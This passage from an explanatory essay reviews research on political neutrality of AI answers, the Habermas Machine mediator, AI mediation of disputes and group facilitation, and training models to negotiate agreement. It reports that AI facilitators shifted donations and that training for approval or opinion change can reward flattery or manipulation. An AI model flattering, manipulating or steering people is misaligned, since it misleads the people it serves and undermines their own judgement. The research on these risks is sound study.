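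For each issue, they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry partisan ones, and collected eight answers to each prompt, for a total of 1,600 across all issues. Five of the eight were default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs.

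Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 1, with neutral as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75.

Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' average approval of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Stray and colleagues first discard every answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. From these they pick the answer with the smallest gap between the sides:

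$$y^*_x=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}(x)}\big|s_1(x,y)-s_2(x,y)\big|.$$

They call this maximum equal approval and propose it as a definition of political neutrality. The table gives average approval across all 20 issues and the share of issues on which each kind of answer met the definition.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
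| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Grok's answers show why the definition needs the frontier. Both sides liked them about equally but liked the balanced answers more. Without the frontier, a refusal that everybody disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

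On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. A side would reach 0.60 if six people in ten were neutral and four agreed, so the score isn't the percentage who approved. Only about 90 people from each side rated each kind of answer on a given issue, so the scores for single issues are much less certain than the averages. Picking the best of eight kinds also makes the top score look slightly better than it is. Even so, on school vouchers and on protection for hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both sides.

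On average, liberals and conservatives each scored balanced answers only 0.06 lower than answers written for their own side, a drop of less than 10%. The drop was larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funds to social services. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

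These results qualify the critique of RLHF, because people who disagreed about a policy could still broadly agree on an answer about it. If people share a standard for good answers, a single model can serve them tolerably well even when they agree on little else.

RLHF may still fail to find the balanced answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators are liberal and 40 are conservative, and that each always picks the answer with the higher score for their side in the table. The liberal answer then beats both the balanced answer and the conservative one by 60 to 40, although the balanced answer has a higher average approval than the liberal one (0.69 against 0.64). Ratings from both sides would show how strongly each side feels, which these comparisons don't record.

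No participant saw both a partisan and a balanced answer about the same issue, so the study can't show which they would choose. Participants also judged replies to strangers' questions. Approval fell when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged, as Ruth's questions about Clare usually are.

The assistant also can't always answer with a balanced explanation. Both sisters might approve of a reply that gives the case for equal shares and the case for shares based on income. But if Ruth has asked for a message to send, the assistant must still choose a figure to ask for or decide not to name one.

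Maximum equal approval also requires someone to define the sides. It gives each side the same weight, which seems reasonable on issues that split the country roughly in half. But if a developer counted a fringe view as a side, that view would have as much influence as every other side. Stray and colleagues say a developer could weight the groups by size instead.

### The political lean of default answers

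Liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did. The gap was largest for GPT, at 0.12, and smallest for Claude, at 0.06. The two groups approved of the balanced answers almost equally, which counts against the explanation that liberals simply like AI more.

Grok was nearly even on average because its lean varied by issue. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other models' lean also varied by issue, and most default answers on school vouchers and hate speech did better with conservatives.

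The researchers tested only finished models, so they can't say how much of this lean comes from RLHF.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator that writes a statement for a whole group. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works in stages:

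1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller reward model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
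5. The machine repeats this to produce several winners, four according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as ordinary RLHF does, but it takes the person's own words as an input. If $o_i$ is the paragraph that person $i$ wrote, the model predicts

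$$P(i\text{ prefers }y\text{ to }y')=\sigma\big(r(o_i,y)-r(o_i,y')\big).$$

The developers train one network on everybody's rankings, but it can give the same statement a high score for one person and a low score for another. The machine therefore uses learned preferences without pooling them into a single score. It combines people's preferences only at the vote, using a rule that anyone can inspect. This rule, the Schulze method, compares candidate statements in pairs by majority, and near-identical drafts can't split the vote.

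A 2022 predecessor combined predicted scores instead of rankings, using rules that ranged from taking the group's average to taking the score of its least satisfied member. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this requires measuring different people's feelings on a common scale and may reward anyone who exaggerates.

### How well the mediator did

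The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers gave 75 groups a sixth member who acted as mediator. These human mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

Members endorsed the machine's statements more strongly even after the researchers controlled for the statements' greater length. Outside raters also found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

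Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. People might favour a later draft just because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran a version of the experiment in which some statements were revised without using the critiques. Members preferred those revised with them.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in every hundred switching to the larger side. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. However, in 60% of rounds, participants said that their view hadn't changed.

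Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups came no closer to agreement. This suggests that the mediation mattered. But these people also wrote no critiques, so part of the difference could come from responding to a draft. They never talked to one another either, so the result is little evidence about ordinary conversation. Groups also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that a good statement can have this effect whoever writes it.

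### What happened to minorities

To estimate how much the minority influenced a statement, the researchers used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority stood at 1 on the line and the minority at −1, the revision would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

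Although the minority gained space in the text, participants' opinions more often moved toward the majority. In groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Some people may have been persuaded by a better argument, and others may have changed their minds because they noticed they were outnumbered, though writing in private should have reduced the pressure to conform.

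The voting rule does little to protect a minority. If three of five members rank the candidates identically, their favourite wins however the other two rank them. The minority can then influence the result only through the drafts and critiques. In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues point out that a developer could choose a different rule to give minority views more weight.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between the way the statements leaned and the way a group's views shifted, so they doubt that the machine's own bias caused the shifts. With a sample this small, they could have missed a modest influence.

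### Errors, scale and the aim of consensus

The 2026 assessment comes largely from the people who built the machine, and it describes several things that could go wrong. Everyone's vote counts equally, but in the first round the reward model's predictions stand in for people's votes. These predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English, and their votes would then count toward statements they don't prefer. One remedy would be to let people see and correct the predictions. People could also misstate their opinions to sway the result in their favor.

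Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, found a related problem on a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions that followed an interview about the topic (0.649), though the size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. A separate profile for each person is of little use if the agent writes what the model would have said without it.

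A statement that hundreds of people can endorse may be too bland to guide a decision. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time. This makes each step easier to check, but it could distort the result. If a majority of six in ten decided every stage, a view held by only 216 of the 1,000 could win. Assigning people to tables at random would make this unlikely.

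*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe also argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. A post in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart, so they have little chance to build trust.

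Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include an agreed account of what the group disagrees about. People may also accept a result because they consider the process fair. This answers part of the objection, but the machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, and people might endorse a vague statement as readily as an honest description of their differences.

### A quarrel over a refund

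People discussing the voting age have little to lose by endorsing a compromise. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studies a dispute with something at stake. In the experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, and GPT‑4o played the buyer. The buyer says the jersey is the wrong one and wants a refund, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. Depending on the condition, there was an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator, and a mediator could step in after each message.

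| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are not statistically significant ($p=0.53$). The experiment was too small to rule out either a useful or a harmful effect. The results are consistent with the AI lowering the failure rate by up to about 25 percentage points or raising it by up to about 11, compared with no mediation.

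The AI appeared to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before its messages to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's on anger and hardly at all on fear.

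Hale and Gratch also measured whether the two sides found a deal that was good for both. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues. The simulated buyer always put 57 on the refund, 16 on removing the seller's review, 14 on keeping its own review and 13 on an apology. Suppose a seller puts 60 on removing the buyer's review, 20 on avoiding a refund, and 10 each on keeping the seller's own review and receiving an apology. If the seller gives a full refund and both remove their reviews, the buyer gets 73 points and the seller 60. If the seller refuses the refund and both reviews stay up, the buyer gets 14 and the seller 30.

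The AI took 38% of its opportunities to suggest trades of this kind, and the human mediators took 7% of theirs. When the two sides cared about different things, they earned more points in total with an AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.056$). The human mediators were crowd workers with no professional training. All the mediators could see both sides' priorities, whereas an assistant working for Ruth knows only what she tells it about Clare.

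### Dividing a charity budget

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people to divide real donations totalling $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group of three discussed three charities for five minutes, and then each member proposed how to divide the money. In the larger study, of 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement.

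Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. There may have been little room for improvement, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion. The rules also encouraged agreement, because groups that agreed more had more say over the final donations. Participants still preferred the rounds with an AI facilitator.

Many participants said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support this. Differences in how often members spoke stayed about the same, and the three members together sent 14 messages per round with a facilitator and 15 without one.

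The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but both results ($p<0.001$) remained significant after correcting for tests of two facilitators on nine charities. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the AI gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them.

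Parisi and colleagues warn that training on human preferences could reward an AI facilitator that feels effective even if it doesn't improve the group's decision. Participants' preference ratings wouldn't show that the AI had changed how the group allocated the money, since nobody saw what the group would have decided without it.

### Approval, agreement and changed opinions

These experiments variously measure whether people reach agreement, change their opinions or approve of the mediator, and success on one measure needn't bring success on another. Suppose a mediator helps Ruth, who thinks Clare should pay £450 a month, and Clare, who thinks £300 is fair. They might settle on £375 while each still believes in her original figure. Or Ruth might learn about the hospital visits and decide that £400 would be fair, but still fail to reach a deal with Clare. They might also both praise the mediator's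 patience without settling anything.

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which one person in a divisive online political conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person, who had no assistant, reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed. The experiment is especially relevant to Ruth and Clare because it recorded the recipient's judgement, and it suggests that helping the sender can also benefit the recipient.

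A change in opinions can also narrow the gap between people or shift their average. If Ruth moves to £400 and Clare to £350, the gap between them shrinks from £150 to £50 while their average stays at £375. If both lower their figures by £100, the average falls but the gap remains. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measures these changes separately. People in some groups reflected on the issue with an AI before discussing it. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme members narrowed most in those groups, but the overall shift in opinion was no larger than in the other groups. The paper treats a change of belief as neither good nor bad in itself, since it could reflect careful thought or steering by the AI.

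Each of these measures would create a different bad incentive if a developer used it as a training target. Training for approval can reward flattery, and training for changed opinions can reward manipulation. Training for agreement can reward getting a tired or less powerful person to accept a bad deal, though it looks safer because both parties must consent.

### Training a model to reach agreement

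In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used agreement as part of a training target. They had Qwen3‑14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. Another language model wrote 1,100 dilemmas for them to discuss. In each negotiation, the two models played one of 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the best quality.

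The copies talked for up to seven turns. After each turn, GPT‑4o mini judged whether they had settled on a concrete plan. If they had, the model being trained wrote a summary of it, and GPT‑4o mini scored the summary from 0 to 5. If they hadn't agreed by the end, the reward was zero.

The score measured "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, vitality and power, meaning the capacity to act on one's intentions. The model negotiated each dilemma eight times, and training compared each reward $r_i$ with the others:

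$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

Training makes the wording of a dialogue more likely if $\hat A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose seven negotiations end in plans that score 4 and one ends without agreement and scores 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 1.32, so $\hat A_i$ is about +0.4 for each success and about −2.6 for the failure. The model therefore learns strongly to avoid what it said in the failed dialogue. The researchers removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

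The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of turns fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different model, GPT‑5.2, then compared answers to 100 new conflicts. The table shows how often it chose the first model's answer over the second's, excluding cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers.

| Comparison | Resolves the conflict better | Higher Collective Agency |
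|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation, against the original | 63% | 62% |
| Trained without negotiation, against the original | 42% | 58% |
| Trained by negotiation, against trained without | 73% | 51% |

The middle row supports part of the critique of RLHF. Training a model to score well on one standard of value improved its answers by that standard but made them worse at resolving conflicts. Adding negotiation removed that drawback, and the model did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and following instructions.

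It isn't clear that the negotiation itself made the difference. The model trained without it practised on open-ended questions instead of dilemmas with opposed personas, so practice on conflicts might explain the difference. Anantaprayoon and colleagues say they haven't separated the effects of the dilemmas, the personas, the dialogue and the training algorithm. The original model reached agreement 91% of the time, so most of the conflicts were probably easy.

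No people took part at any stage. Both negotiators were versions of the same model, with the same knowledge and habits of speech, and their personas stayed fixed. Ruth may stop wanting the £450 once she hears about the hospital, but a persona defined by a preference for low costs must keep that preference throughout. The method adds a second party to training but still assumes that each party's values are static.

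It also keeps a single standard for judging the result. The reward depends on the dilemma and the final summary, with no separate score for how well the plan satisfies either persona. One negotiator could give up everything its persona cared about, and the pair could still get full marks from GPT‑4o mini. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean "premature compromise" and suggest measuring how well a solution meets both sides' objectives.

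One of their examples shows how a model can agree too easily. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and says that this will ensure the prisoner's exoneration. But the client may refuse, and then the therapist must still choose between confidentiality and justice, a choice the negotiators avoided.

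A negotiator should sometimes refuse a deal. If Clare can't pay £450 without missing her rent, a dialogue in which she gives in could earn up to 5 points, while one in which she refuses for all seven turns earns nothing. A developer could reward a plan only if it leaves each side better off than having no deal. The developer could also give some reward for ending with an accurate account of what each side won't accept, since Ruth might learn more from knowing why Clare can't pay than from a promise that Clare will break.
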